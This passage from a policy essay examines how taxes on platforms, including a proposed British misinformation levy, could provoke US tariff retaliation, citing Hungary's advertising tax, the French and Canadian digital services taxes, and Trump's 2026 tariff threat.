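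Weaker constitutional limits also give less protection against abuse. In 2014 Hungary introduced a progressive tax on advertising revenue with a top rate of 40 per cent, soon raised to 50. Much of the burden fell on RTL, the country's largest independent broadcaster. The tax closely resembled Louisiana's, yet the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the Commission had failed to show that the progressive rates were illegal aid to smaller companies. By then Hungary had cut the rates for other reasons.

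### The threat of tariffs

Most of the large platforms are American, so a levy in another country can lead to a trade dispute. On 26 June 2026, in response to European countries that were considering digital services taxes, President Donald Trump wrote that any country imposing one on American companies would immediately face a 100 per cent tariff on all goods it sent to the United States. Hutchinson (2026), in *Trump threatens tariffs over EU digital taxes*, reports that the tariff would override existing trade deals.

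The threat may be legally hard to carry out. The usual American procedure requires an investigation before retaliating against an unfair foreign tax, and its past use was much narrower. After France passed a digital services tax in 2019, American officials proposed tariffs of up to 100 per cent on $2.4 billion of French goods, including champagne, and later suspended a smaller version of the tariffs. But a threat can work before anyone tests it in court. Canada withdrew its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

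A misinformation levy would depend on what a platform showed people, unlike an ordinary digital services tax, but the US government may not accept that distinction. In September 2026 a White House spokesman, Kush Desai, responded to Australia's draft rules on algorithmic feeds, which contain no tax, by denouncing "digital services taxes, fines, and other forms of extortion", as Stan reported. Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, rejected the description and said that a sovereign country had the right to defend its parents and children.

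Popa-Wyatt's plan is especially exposed to retaliation because it would collect the British levy through the existing Digital Services Tax. Britain sells roughly £60 billion of goods a year to the United States. If a 100 per cent tariff stopped a tenth of those sales, exporters would lose £6 billion a year in sales, more than twice the £2.7 billion a year that the levy might raise. The loss to the country would be smaller, because some exporters would find other customers, but it would fall on carmakers and distillers that have nothing to do with misinformation.

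A country could reduce the risk of retaliation by applying the levy to every large platform on the same terms, including Chinese-owned TikTok. Kazemi and Mihalcea suggest that fairness might instead mean taxing foreign firms on a larger base, so that they don't undercut domestic companies. If a country other than the United States did this, American officials would have good evidence of discrimination. Acting jointly would be safer than acting alone, though the EU would need all 27 members to agree, and each has its own exports to protect.
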